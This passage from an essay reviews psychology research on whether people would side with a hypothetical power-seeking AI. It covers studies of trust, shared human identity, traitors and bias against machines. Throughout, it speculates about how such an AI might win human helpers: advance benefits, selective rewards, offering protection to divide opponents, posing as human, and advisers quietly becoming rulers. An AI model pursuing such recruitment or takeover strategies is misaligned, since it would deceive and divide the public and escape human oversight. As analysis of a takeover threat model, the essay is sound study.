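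People might see a single AI system running as thousands of copies very differently, because they expect AI to be consistent. *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a European Association of Social Psychology meeting, summarises six studies by Roy Schulman, Yochanan Bigman and Melissa Ferguson in which 2,744 participants expected an AI's performance to vary less than a person's. People may also expect an AI's copies to behave alike, in which case a promise from one copy would seem to commit the others. That is a guess, because the studies tested expectations about an AI's performance, not about whether it keeps its word.

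Marlena Fraune, who studies how people respond to robots, and several colleagues found that people felt more threatened by a group of robots that looked and acted alike than by a varied group. People were also more likely to see minds in the varied robots. So the features that make a group of machines look like a unit may also make each machine look more like a part than an individual. People could still treat the group as a side, as they do with armies, whose uniforms make soldiers look like parts of a unit too.

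It takes little for people to see two machines as acting together. *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) describes an experiment in which 48 participants each sat at a table with two robots that resembled desk lamps and gambled chocolate coins on finding an ace among three cards. The "Dealer" seemed to shuffle the cards and played against the participant, while the "Advisor" pressed a button to recommend a card. The Advisor was right in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, which was double or nothing, it gave half of the participants a wrong recommendation, and they lost everything they had won. The robots then turned towards each other and bobbed up and down as if celebrating.

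Of the 24 people who received the bad advice, 16 said in interviews that the Advisor had worked with the Dealer to deceive them. One participant said, "They set me up." Only two thought the bad advice was a mistake. In the other group, which always received correct advice, nobody brought up the robots' intentions, but ten people felt that the Advisor was trying to help them, and some described it as a teammate.

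These participants treated a pair of robot lamps as if the lamps had aims, acted together and could take or betray a person's side. But the lamps' joint celebration strongly hinted that they were working together, and the participants were mostly students playing for sweets. The questionnaire evidence was also weaker than the interview evidence. Participants who got the bad advice placed the two robots closer together on a diagram, but the difference was only borderline significant. People may also call a machine treacherous while they are upset and change their minds the next day.

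### Telling supporters from opponents

Many people who use AI for emotional or social purposes feel that it understands them. Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 such US adults in May 2026 for *The Rise of AI Companions*. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 43% of them agreed that "AI understands me as a person", and 31% considered their chatbot a friend. These people are far from typical, since the survey left out everyone who uses AI only for work or not at all.

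A person can feel understood by a chatbot without being recognised as an ally. A chatbot that is warm to everybody doesn't distinguish supporters from opponents, and its users presumably know that it would be just as warm to their enemies. An AI contender would have to treat people differently according to what they had done for it. People might easily believe that an AI could do this, because so much of their lives passes through computers. A human faction often has to rely on informers with grudges to learn who has helped it.

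Favours from an AI may win less goodwill than favours from a person. In three experiments included in the EASP programme, Katarzyna Miazek and Konrad Bocian had 1,880 participants judge financial decisions. Participants thought better of a decision-maker who had unfairly favoured them than of one who had favoured someone else. This bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI, which the researchers attributed to participants liking the AI less and seeing less mind in it. This suggests that an AI could still attract supporters by rewarding them, but they would be less likely to convince themselves that it was fair than if a person had rewarded them.

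### Believing its promises

In a February poll by the Economist and YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans said they trusted AI not much or not at all, and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 22% of chatbot users had felt manipulated while using one.

It isn't clear what people mean when they say they trust or distrust AI. Someone may distrust a chatbot because it invents facts, which has little to do with whether it would keep a bargain. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) comes closer to measuring belief in AI's good faith, by reporting whether people are confident that AI will act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said they were, and attitudes have since shifted along party lines. But an AI, like many human rulers,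 could serve the public badly and still reward its supporters well.

People's stated trust in an AI may also differ from how they act. Louis Teitelbaum and colleagues, also in the EASP programme, compared the two in small studies of 99 Israeli students and 101 British online workers. The typical student said that one ChatGPT answer about public opinion was worth as much as a poll of 100 people, and the typical worker said 30. But when participants revised their own opinions after seeing an answer, they gave ChatGPT's answer much less weight than a single anonymous person's.

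Schulman and colleagues found that people changed their minds about an AI faster than about a person, whether its performance had improved or declined, because they expected the AI to be consistent. The difference disappeared when the researchers told participants that the AI and the human varied equally. If the same holds for honesty, an AI that had kept a few promises would look dependable sooner than a human ally with the same record, and a single betrayal would damage its reputation more. The gamblers in the lamp experiment reacted in much this way. They did not forgive a bad tenth recommendation after nine good ones, and 15 of the 20 who then talked about robots in general were negative about them, compared with 1 of 22 in the other group.

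This makes it harder for an AI to win people over, since one system's broken promise could discredit others that had nothing to do with it. An AI could partly solve this problem by providing benefits in advance, perhaps the technologies that Carl Shulman imagined it offering to lagging countries. But no benefit provided in advance would show how the AI would behave after it had won, when its supporters would most need it to keep its word.

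### Punishing the AI or its makers

When an AI does something wrong, people can blame the AI or the humans who built it, and their choice gives some indication of whose side they think the AI is on. The EASP programme summarises three experiments on this by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht. In the first, people reasoned about AI wrongdoing in the abstract, and their initial intuition was to sanction the creators, not the AI.

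In the other two, participants dealt directly with an AI that had committed a moral violation. They played a trust game, in which one player typically gives money to another and hopes to get back a fair share of the proceeds. Participants could then respond to reform the AI, deter it, or punish it as retribution. They preferred retribution, which meant taking away the AI's tokens, even when they knew that it would never be aware of the punishment.

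Gray and colleagues found that people think a character deserves punishment to the extent that they see agency in it. If that applies here, the players in de Mello and Inzlicht's games had come to treat the AI as responsible for what it did, as people treat an opponent. The players may instead have been venting, like someone who kicks a vending machine. The two researchers also describe a choice between retribution, reform and deterrence, which doesn't show that players would have spared the creators if they could have punished them too.

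Even so, the contrast matters for the question of sides, because most people will first hear about an AI contender in the news, while some will deal with it directly. A newspaper reader thinking about it in the abstract may see a company that has lost control of its product, while a minister who has been bargaining with the AI for a week may see a party that has kept or broken its word. If so, the people best placed to help an AI would also be the most likely to see it as having a side.

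When an AI makes a mistake, people also look for a human who could have stepped in. Samuel Meyers and colleagues report seven studies, with 1,838 participants, of machines such as self-driving cars and surgical systems. Participants blamed the human operator more for the AI's mistake when the operator could have switched the machine to manual mode. People will probably see an AI that is visibly under someone's control as that person's responsibility, and they may start to see it as an agent in its own right only when nobody seems able to switch it off.

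### Joining the people behind the AI

Americans are more worried about the people who use AI than about AI itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll in September in which 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to choose between the two, so many of the 52% may also take the threat from autonomous agents seriously. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

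People also see AI as serving the purposes of whoever makes it. When CBS News asked Americans in May 2026 why AI companies encourage people to use AI, the motives they attributed to the companies ranged from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders, so an AI that looked like their tool would face a good deal of hostility unrelated to its being a machine.

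People can also see an AI as part of a political camp. In another contribution to the EASP meeting, Tobias Wingen, Marlene Altenmüller and Angela Dorrough found that people trusted a chatbot more when its politics seemed to match their own. They ran four studies in the United States and Germany, with 1,752 participants. Trust changed when the researchers experimentally changed a model's supposed ideology, and people were more willing to rely on a model's recommendations when they thought it was politically similar to them.

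Nationality probably works in a similar way. Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett studied how people in the United States, Britain and Australia respond to the idea that a rival human group is developing AI. Messages about the rival's AI made people feel more threatened. They did not increase explicit support for loosening AI regulation, but they made people more willing to go along with it.

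If people see an AI as the instrument of a company, a party or a state, then joining its side feels like joining that company, party or state. They would weigh what they weigh with any human faction, such as whether it is likely to win and whether they can stand its leaders. They might never consider loyalty to humanity, because joining wouldn't seem like leaving humanity. Joining a rival nation or a despised company would still conflict with their sense of who they are. That conflict can be strong, but people in the previous section's wars often overcame it.

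The war Kokotajlo imagined, between humans and humans with AI advisers, could end in AI rule. The side with the advisers wins, but by then the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't. Most people who joined the winning faction would have chosen a human side for human reasons. They would not have sided with an AI in the sense used here, because they didn't know the AI was a contender, but they would have helped it just as much.

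Some of them would discover later that their orders now came from the adviser. An officer who found this out would have to decide whether to leave a side rather than whether to join one, and by then might have comrades there and enemies elsewhere. Many of the Soviet citizens in German service had been in that position. Loyalty to humanity might keep someone from enlisting with an AI but not be enough to make them desert.

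### Joining the AI itself

People who see an AI as an agent in its own right have more reason to fear it. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Gray's research might suggest the opposite, because he argues that people tend to sort others into those who act and those who suffer, and so imagine that heroes and villains alike feel little pain. Perhaps respondents reasoned that an AI that could feel could also resent people or want things for itself.

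But people can also bargain with an agent, which they can't do with a flood or a calculator. An AI that wants something and remembers who helped it might spare or reward its supporters, so the same beliefs that make it frightening also make joining it conceivable. Someone who thinks it will probably win could even join early out of fear.

Seeing an AI as an agent also makes people notice that it isn't human. Someone who would have joined its human owners without much thought now has to consider that a machine is asking for help. Any bias against AI for not being biological, or any loyalty to other people because they are human, would be most likely to affect the choice at this point.

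There are signs that Americans would want humans to stay in charge. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important that their government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried by Shulman's argument that governments would deal with an AI for fear of their rivals. However, respondents rated each goal separately, and they did not have to consider a case in which China had already accepted the AI's offer.

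## Does a nonhuman rival make people feel human first?

An AI that competes with humans for people's support might make people more loyal to humanity, and so less willing to side with the AI. In daily life people rarely think of themselves as human, because everyone they deal with is human too. They think of themselves as Kenyans, Catholics or nurses. A powerful nonhuman rival could change that. Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) suggest in *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* that robot workers might lead people to put aside their differences, much as an alien attack does in the film *Independence Day*.

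The film makes unity easy, though. Its aliens want to exterminate everyone and offer nobody a deal, so governments have no reason to join them. An AI that needed human help would presumably offer some people deals, and to stay united, people would have to keep feeling human first despite those offers.

### A wider "we"

The comparison draws on the common ingroup identity model, developed by the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio. The model builds on the finding that people favour their own group, and adds that they can change their minds about who belongs to it. An engineer and a salesman who usually see each other as outsiders may start to think of themselves as "us" when a rival firm tries to buy their company. When people adopt a wider "we", they extend the favouritism they already showed their own group to the former outsiders. They remain just as partial, and may treat anyone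 outside the wider group as they did before.

The broadest human group identity includes all people and excludes machines. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) call this panhumanism. They cite a study in which roommates of different ethnicities were more likely to become friends if they defined themselves by a common human identity.

People do not always see everyone in a wider group as an equal member. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, discuss how majorities tend to picture the wider group in their own image, so that "American" comes to mean people like themselves and everyone else looks like a poor example. The same could happen with "human". A government might sincerely believe it was defending humanity against an AI while mostly thinking of its own citizens and their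 way of life. Stone (2007), in *Superordinate and subgroup identification*, proposed that the effect of a wider category depends on how strongly people identify with it and with their original group.

Jeboda and his co-authors also ran an experiment in which a stronger sense of shared identity did not clearly change behaviour. They had 658 White, non-Latine US adults exchange five rounds of messages with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot argued that they and immigrants from Latin America were part of one American society. Compared with people who had chatted about technology, these participants were less inclined to see the immigrants as a separate group and said they were somewhat more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, for example by signing petitions. The researchers then offered everyone a chance to sign up for emails from three organisations that help immigrants. Participants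 signed up for an average of 0.30 of the three after the shared-identity conversation and 0.27 after the technology conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Leaving an email address is one of the easiest ways to help. However, nearly two-thirds of the people in the shared-identity conversation misidentified its main message afterwards, often because they thought the chatbot had praised having two identities at once. A clearer message might have had a larger effect.

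### Six studies of robots and prejudice

Jackson and colleagues asked whether robots could lead people to see more humans as part of their own group, without anybody arguing for it. They reasoned that the large differences between humans and robots would make differences among humans look smaller. They wrote that Latinos and Asians may eat different foods, "but at least they eat." They report six studies with 3,312 participants in all.

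In the first, 181 people rated how anxious various groups made them. People more anxious about robots tended to be less prejudiced against immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, but the correlations were weak (between −0.16 and −0.25). The researchers also subtracted each person's average response before running their regressions. This is a common way to correct for people who rate everything highly, but it can produce a negative relationship by itself, because someone who rates robots above their own average must rate something else below it.

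In Study 2, an experiment, participants read a news article saying either that robots were taking more and more human jobs or that the robot workforce was a fad. Those who read about the rise of robots reported less anxiety about other human groups and named fewer groups they would refuse to live near. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22). At that size, a random person who had read about the rise of robots would be less prejudiced than a random person from the other condition about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Both results were barely statistically significant, and a third, on hostility to immigrants, narrowly missed significance. There was no neutral article, so the one calling robots a fad may have contributed to the differences.

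In Study 3, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of the four human outgroups in five roles, such as marrying their child, operating on them or commanding their country's military. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in the same roles, and they rated the human outgroups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. The researchers took this as evidence that robots make people more accepting of each other. They may be right, but participants may also have given the human outgroups higher scores simply because they were comparing them with a robot, without feeling any common humanity.

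Study 4 measured discrimination in an imaginary economy. The 729 participants played the treasurer of a future community and gave its members bonuses of $0 to $200, with a budget for an average of $100 each. When the community was entirely human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers on average. When robots also lived and worked there, the gap was $1.29. The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change was not statistically significant. The robots weren't threatening anyone, and the researchers had told participants that robots and humans had roughly equal status, so the effect, if it is real, doesn't depend on fear. It is also small, since even the $4.67 gap was less than 5% of an average bonus, and it was measured with imaginary money.

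The last two studies tested whether the drop in prejudice came from panhumanism. In Study 5, 583 people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time they had been very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted themselves and twelve human groups into two boxes. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in their own box. People who put more groups in their own box also expressed less prejudice. The researchers multiplied these two relationships and found a statistically significant "indirect effect" of writing about robots on prejudice.

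Yet the people who had written about robots were no less prejudiced overall than the others on any of the three measures. The second relationship is also only a correlation, and perhaps tolerant people just put more groups in their own box. The researchers suggest that the effect was missing by chance, or because the sorting task was so absorbing that people forgot about robots. Both are possible, but anyone who trusts the significant results in Study 2, which were barely distinguishable from chance, should take this null result just as seriously.

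Study 6 did find an overall effect. Its 607 participants included large numbers of Black and Hispanic Americans, and the results were similar across racial groups. Those who read about robots chose pictures in which circles labelled "You" and "Humanity" overlapped more, and rated human outgroups about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. But the text also asked them to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, so some of them may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

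Combining the studies, Jackson and colleagues estimated an average effect of d = 0.26. No direct replication seems to have appeared since, so the estimate still rests on one team's online experiments. VICE's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* objected at the time that fighting racism isn't so simple. In the nearest recent test, *Less Rage Against the Machine?*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) showed people an AI discriminating, which did not change how they felt about feminists or their campaigns for women. Seeing humans discriminate made no difference either, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect much.

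### People who know AI well

The experiments on robot workers lasted a few minutes, whereas *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023) looked at people's longer experience of AI. It surveyed 806 Chinese adults about how often they used AI products that take some understanding to operate, and how strongly they identified with all humans compared with how strongly they identified with Chinese people. The correlation was 0.30, so differences in AI experience accounted for about 9% of the variation in this relative identification with all humans. Being around easy-to-use AI products was not significantly correlated with it.

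When Wang and Peng repeated the survey half a year later with 886 people, experience with AI no longer had a significant direct relationship with human identity, only an indirect one. People with more experience tended to see AI as more humanlike and closer to human ability, and those who saw it this way identified more with humanity. This fits Tajfel and Turner's idea that groups compete for standing only with outgroups worth comparing themselves to. Both surveys date from 2020 and early 2021. AI has come much closer to human ability since then, so if seeing AI as humanlike and capable makes people identify more with humanity, it should now be doing so for more people.

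The relationship may not be causal. In Wang and Peng's third survey, of 981 people, it persisted after they adjusted for education, travel abroad and fear of losing jobs to AI, but people who feel strongly about humanity as a whole might also take more interest in new technology. Their main measure is also ambiguous. They subtracted identification with China from identification with humanity, so someone could score highly by caring little about China. A smaller study without this subtraction still found a correlation of 0.36 among 90 Chinese participants and 0.71 among 87 Americans.

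An existing feeling of "we" might also make AI look more threatening. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) links using "we" rather than "I" to seeing AI as a greater threat. This fits with people seeing AI as a danger to their group, but "we" can mean a family or a company as easily as the human race.

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) examines something closer to the feeling that might keep someone from joining an AI. In ten studies, people who believed that AI's gains were humanity's losses felt that AI threatened human identity. They responded by refusing to identify with AI and by denying that it was competent, especially when it was superior to humans. The refusal resembles what people might feel if siding with an AI conflicted with their identity as humans, but the studies concerned reluctance to use AI, which is very different from refusing to help it win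 power. Denying AI's competence could also delay joining for a reason unrelated to loyalty, since people who think an AI is incompetent will expect it to lose.

### When machines set people against one another

Jackson and colleagues also reported evidence against their own hypothesis. Across 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also saw larger increases in open prejudice against outgroups. Rising unemployment explained part of this. They suggest that people respond differently to a humanoid robot, which resembles a member of another group, than to a supermarket's self-checkout, which only changes how the shop works. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* explains that gradual job losses with no obvious cause leave people competing for the jobs that remain.

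An AI that openly sought power would look more like a rival group than a self-checkout machine does. But if an AI worked through companies and governments, as in Shulman's scenario, most people might notice only lost jobs and higher prices, and they might blame foreigners for both.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes twelve studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz with similar results. In seven of them, which used American and European data from 1986 to 2017, the worse people thought automation was for workers, the more negative their attitudes to immigrants tended to be, even after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and other worries about jobs. In an experiment, participants decided what percentage of various kinds of workers a company should lay off. They laid off more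 immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring.

That result seems to contradict Study 4, where the presence of robots reduced discrimination. The reason may be that Jackson's treasurers were handing out bonuses to people who already had a salary, while Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's participants had to decide who would lose their job. People may find it easy to feel human first when there is enough for everyone. An AI contender that wanted to divide its opponents could exploit this by offering medicine or protection to some people but not others.

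Robots may make people less generous in general. *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024) found in seven of eight studies that people who felt threatened by robots were less inclined to help others, apparently because the threat made them anxious about humanity's future. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes research in which machines that seem to have feelings led people to see other humans as less human. In the first experiment, 195 people watched a robot either dance or do parkour, then considered proposals to treat employees worse, such as giving them meal-replacement shakes instead of hot meals.

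The Covid-19 pandemic was a real nonhuman threat to everyone, and it seems to have made people in China feel more Chinese. In unpublished data that Wang and Peng describe, national identity was considerably stronger among people surveyed in June 2020 than among others surveyed that January, while identification with humanity did not change significantly. People can't side with a virus, as they might with an AI. But governments responded to the pandemic by closing their borders and competing for masks and vaccines, and they would probably compete over an AI contender too.

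In the studies of AI rivalry by Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett, the outgroup was other humans. Their first survey, of 913 people, found that those who felt threatened by an outgroup were more likely to favour deregulating AI. So were people who trusted AI, people who thought their own group was exceptional and underappreciated, and people who preferred some groups to dominate others. Messages about a rival's AI did not lead participants to openly support looser regulation. According to the EASP programme, the messages did make participants more willing to tolerate and accept it, and changed how they judged leaders who introduced it.

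This matters because a government often needs only its voters' consent. If voters put up with weaker rules because they fear China, their leaders can take risks with AI that few of those voters would have asked for. The same might be true of a deal with an AI contender, although none of these studies covered one. But the public's fear of rivals has limits. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a British survey in which only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules, and 89% agreed that AI products should not be released until they were proved safe.

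### Tolerance and loyalty

Even if Jackson and colleagues are right that robots make people a little less prejudiced, liking other people more is different from refusing to betray them. Participants in these experiments lost nothing by rating an immigrant highly as a surgeon, and no robot offered them money to give a low rating. A person could welcome a foreign son-in-law and still hand over a list of dissidents to save their own son. Someone who intensely dislikes foreigners could also refuse to help a machine rule them, even if refusing meant death.

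Wang and Peng mention rescuers who risked their lives to help Jewish strangers escape the Holocaust and explained that they were members of "the human family". So a common human identity can clearly matter when the stakes are high. But rescuers were a small minority in every occupied country, and people explaining a brave act years later may misremember why they did it. The rescuers were also responding to people in front of them who needed help, whereas an official who gives an AI access to a power station might harm only people they would never meet.

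Panhumanism could also widen the gap between people's willingness to join a human faction and to join an AI, even if their resistance to the AI stayed the same. If people feel closer to all humans, they should find it easier to join a foreign human contender, because its members seem less foreign. Someone measuring only the gap might then mistake greater tolerance of other humans for greater resistance to AI.

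### Traitors

Groups keep their members partly through affection and partly by punishing those who leave. They can also be harsher to a bad member than to an equally bad outsider, which José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens named the black sheep effect in 1988. In their experiments, Belgian students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but rated unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. The usual explanation is that a bad member damages the group's good opinion of itself, and condemning that person helps repair it.

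The law of war draws a similar distinction. A captured enemy soldier has the rights of a prisoner of war, while a citizen who fought for the same enemy can face trial for treason. Around the liberation of France in 1944, French people killed roughly 9,000 suspected collaborators without a proper trial, and crowds shaved the heads of about 20,000 women, many accused of relationships with Germans. Norway executed Vidkun Quisling, who had led its collaborationist government, and his surname became a word for a traitor.

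People might therefore hate an AI's human helpers more than the AI itself. Some experiments with robots hint at this. In *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, people played a reaction-time game in teams of humans and robots. They took extra pleasure in an opponent's misfortune when that opponent was the slowest member of the losing team and so could be blamed for it, but only if the opponent was human. *Our Robots, Our Team* notes that in earlier studies people favoured their own side over the other more strongly when comparing humans than when comparing robots. However, researchers had assigned the humans to the opposing teams, so those humans hadn't defected from anything.

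"Traitor to humanity" would in some ways be a heavier charge than treason to a country. A traitor to one country can often find a welcome in another, as the British spy Kim Philby did in Moscow, but someone who had helped an AI against every country could turn only to the AI and its other helpers. Everyone alive could also claim to be a victim. Jurists set an old legal precedent for this idea when they called pirates enemies of all mankind and held that any state could punish them.

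But humanity has no courts or police of its own, and most people identify more strongly with their country than with all humans. The two charges could also conflict if a government accepted an AI's offer, as Shulman fears some would. An officer who sabotaged the deal would be a traitor to the country, and one who carried it out would be a traitor to humanity. The first could go to prison, while the second might face nothing worse than the contempt of foreigners, at least while that government lasted. An officer who cooperated could also claim to have protected people by doing so. Marshal Pétain, who led France's collaborationist government, said at his trial in 1945 that he had been a shield for the French. The court sentenced him to death anyway, though de Gaulle commuted the sentence to life imprisonment.

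So the charge of betraying humanity would probably weigh most on people whose own country and friends were resisting the AI, because they would also be betraying the people they knew. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined people rallying to "defend humanity" against powerful nonhuman arrivals. Those who sided with an AI while living among such resisters might fear their neighbours more than any court.

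That fear would last only while the human side seemed able to win. Someone who thinks the AI has a 90% chance of winning would see at most a 10% chance of facing a tribunal afterwards, so the threat of later punishment weakens as joining becomes more attractive. The human side could still punish people immediately in places it controlled, which is one reason territory mattered so much in the civil wars Kalyvas studied.

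Harsh punishment can also keep defectors from coming back. Many of Vlasov's men stayed with him because they expected no mercy from the Soviet government, which hanged him in 1946. Sudan's army, by contrast, accepted Keikal after he had fought for its enemy for more than a year, and it gained his fighters too. A human coalition fighting an AI might also have to choose between punishing and accepting engineers who had kept the AI's machines running but now wanted to switch them off.

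## Would bias against machines or disgust keep people away?

Someone who felt no loyalty to other people and no fear of their revenge might still refuse to side with an AI because of what it is. They might believe that a machine counts for less than a living creature, or they might find the idea of serving a machine revolting. Each reaction can occur without the other. A farmer may think that pigs count for less than people and still feel at ease among them. A nurse may gag at a wound and still care a great deal about the patient. Bernard Williams imagined aliens who were benevolent but disgusting.

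The difference between bias and disgust matters because a good offer may win over someone who has a low opinion of machines, but not someone who is disgusted by them.

### Machines that count for less

Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (*Substratism*, 2026) ran five studies with 2,129 participants to measure substratism, the bias against AI for not being biological. They registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. They started with a large pool of statements for people to agree or disagree with. An earlier paper, *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022), used a shorter list, with statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Answers to the statements in the new pool rose and fell together, so the researchers treated substratism as a single attitude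 and cut the pool to eight statements. Two more studies with new participants supported this.

People with higher scores also tended to feel more threatened by AI. But the scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices or with the usual causes of prejudice. That is unusual, because people hostile to one minority are often hostile to others. Even bias against animals is stronger among people who like some human groups to dominate others. If substratism really is separate, a person's tolerance of foreigners would do little to predict how they would treat a machine, and the people most willing to join a foreign army might not be those most willing to join an AI.

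The last two studies tested whether the scale predicted people's choices. Higher scorers were more inclined to put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donations, and less inclined to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. Sabine Hossenfelder's *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents* describes some of the dilemmas. Participants imagined exact digital copies of humans and pigs, with the same thoughts, memories and capacity for pain. They would rather save one biological human than roughly 1,000 digital ones, and they made the same choice for pigs.

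Loyalty to humanity can't explain the choice about pigs, so bias against machines seems to be a separate barrier. Participants may also have doubted that a digital pig could feel anything, despite what the researchers told them to imagine.

But all these choices were about whom to protect, and people can help an AI contender without caring about its welfare. Substratism might even make some deals easier, since people don't usually feel like traitors for using a tool. It would be a bigger obstacle for an AI that tried to recruit people by appealing to its own rights or suffering.

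### Robots that pass for people

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, studied how people would treat robots indistinguishable from humans. In the first of six experiments, 204 people looked at a photograph of a person or robot and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel around it. Some saw one of today's humanlike robots. Others saw a real person, and the researchers told half of them that the person was an advanced robot. On a comfort scale from 0 to 10, real people scored 7.01, the same people described as robots 5.67, and the actual robots 4.30.

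A second experiment put the supposed robot behind the counter of a pharmacy. The 301 participants expected to be much less comfortable shopping there (5.35) than in a pharmacy with a human employee (9.11). They rated the robot 1.68 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, and the human 8.60. In a third experiment, researchers told 201 participants that the robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". People still rated the robot as a worse shop assistant than the human (5.27 against 6.83), and those who saw it as less of a living organism also tended to deny it consciousness, empathy and a soul.

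The first three experiments don't establish De Freitas and colleagues' conclusion that people deny these qualities to robots because it suits them, rather than through rational assessment. A robot could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is enough to show consciousness, so people can doubt a robot's inner life without being prejudiced.

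Their sixth experiment is better evidence. Some of its 519 participants were told that humanlike robots worked in radioactive mines, where the radiation eventually killed them. Compared with people who heard nothing about mines, these participants thought the robots less able to understand that they were being harmed (40 against 47 on a 100-point scale) and showed them less moral concern (35 against 51). Ratings on both measures barely fell for robots that wore out with age. A robot's job doesn't affect what its mind can do, so people seem to have lowered their opinion of the robots to feel better about using them. Someone hoping for an AI's protection would have the opposite motive, and might come to think well of its mind.

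People's attitudes also shifted after they heard an argument. In the fourth experiment, 200 people watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who heard that robots could were more comfortable with the idea of a robot in a shop (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in one as a companion (3.50 against 1.87), although their interest in companionship was still low. They also felt more strongly that robots blurred the line between humans and machines. When participants could direct a dollar to an organisation for or against humanlike robots, 50% of those who heard that robots could have minds chose the one in favour, compared with 40% of those who heard that they couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

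The fifth experiment is relevant to an AI that recruits people while posing as a human, like the fake Yakuza that Patel imagined. Some of the 610 participants first rated a shop assistant they believed to be human, then learned that it was a robot and rated it again. Their second rating averaged 5.53, no better than the 5.67 from people who had known all along that it was a robot. A human assistant averaged 6.44. The good first impression apparently gave the robot no lasting advantage, but it came from a photograph, and someone who had worked with a disguised AI for years would have more to lose by leaving it.

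That gap between robot and human was less than one point on an 11-point scale. Among the 35% of participants with the least general bias against robots, there was no reliable gap when they knew from the start that the assistant was a robot. These are also opinions about shopping, and a person who would rather buy cough syrup from a human might still accept a machine's protection in a war.

### Matching answers and unwelcome advice

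A University of Melbourne experiment on dividing resources found no extra bias against AI. *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiments without groups in which people gave more money to a stranger who had made the same choice as they had. Each of 500 Americans saw dots flash on a screen and guessed whether there were more or fewer than a given number. They then learned whether another participant, either a human or an AI, had guessed the same, and allocated resources to that participant.

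The researchers expected people to discriminate more when the other participant was an AI. They scored discrimination from −12 to 12, with positive scores for favouring whoever had guessed the same as the participant. On the two measures that compared favouritism with fairness and with the largest total payout, participants averaged about 3 whether they faced an AI or a human. The estimated difference was 0.05 points (plausible range about −0.5 to 0.6). People who distrusted AI, or had little experience of it, discriminated no more than others.

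So when people knew almost nothing about the AI, they cared whether they agreed with it but did not seem to care that it was an AI. That fits the finding that people trust a chatbot more when its politics match theirs. But the scores measured how much difference agreement made, so they could have missed a tendency to give less to AIs in general. The participants were also fairly keen on AI, and it isn't clear what giving money to an AI meant to them. Of the 500 participants, 32 suspected that there was no other participant or doubted the story about paying an AI, although leaving them out changed little.

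Bias is clearer when an AI gives a moral opinion. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with over 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They were especially wary of utilitarian AI advice, which accepts harm to some people for a greater total benefit. An AI contender seeking helpers would probably have to make utilitarian arguments, because it would be asking them to harm people now for a better future.

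Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, had 153 people read answers to dilemmas, guess whether a human or a language model had written each one, and say whether they agreed. They agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI. Yet in the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, and tended to guess that humans had written the answers they liked. Believing that a machine wrote an answer may make people agree with it less, or people may dislike an answer first and then guess that a machine wrote it. The models were from the GPT-3.5 family, which is now very old, and current models would presumably argue better.

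### What disgust does

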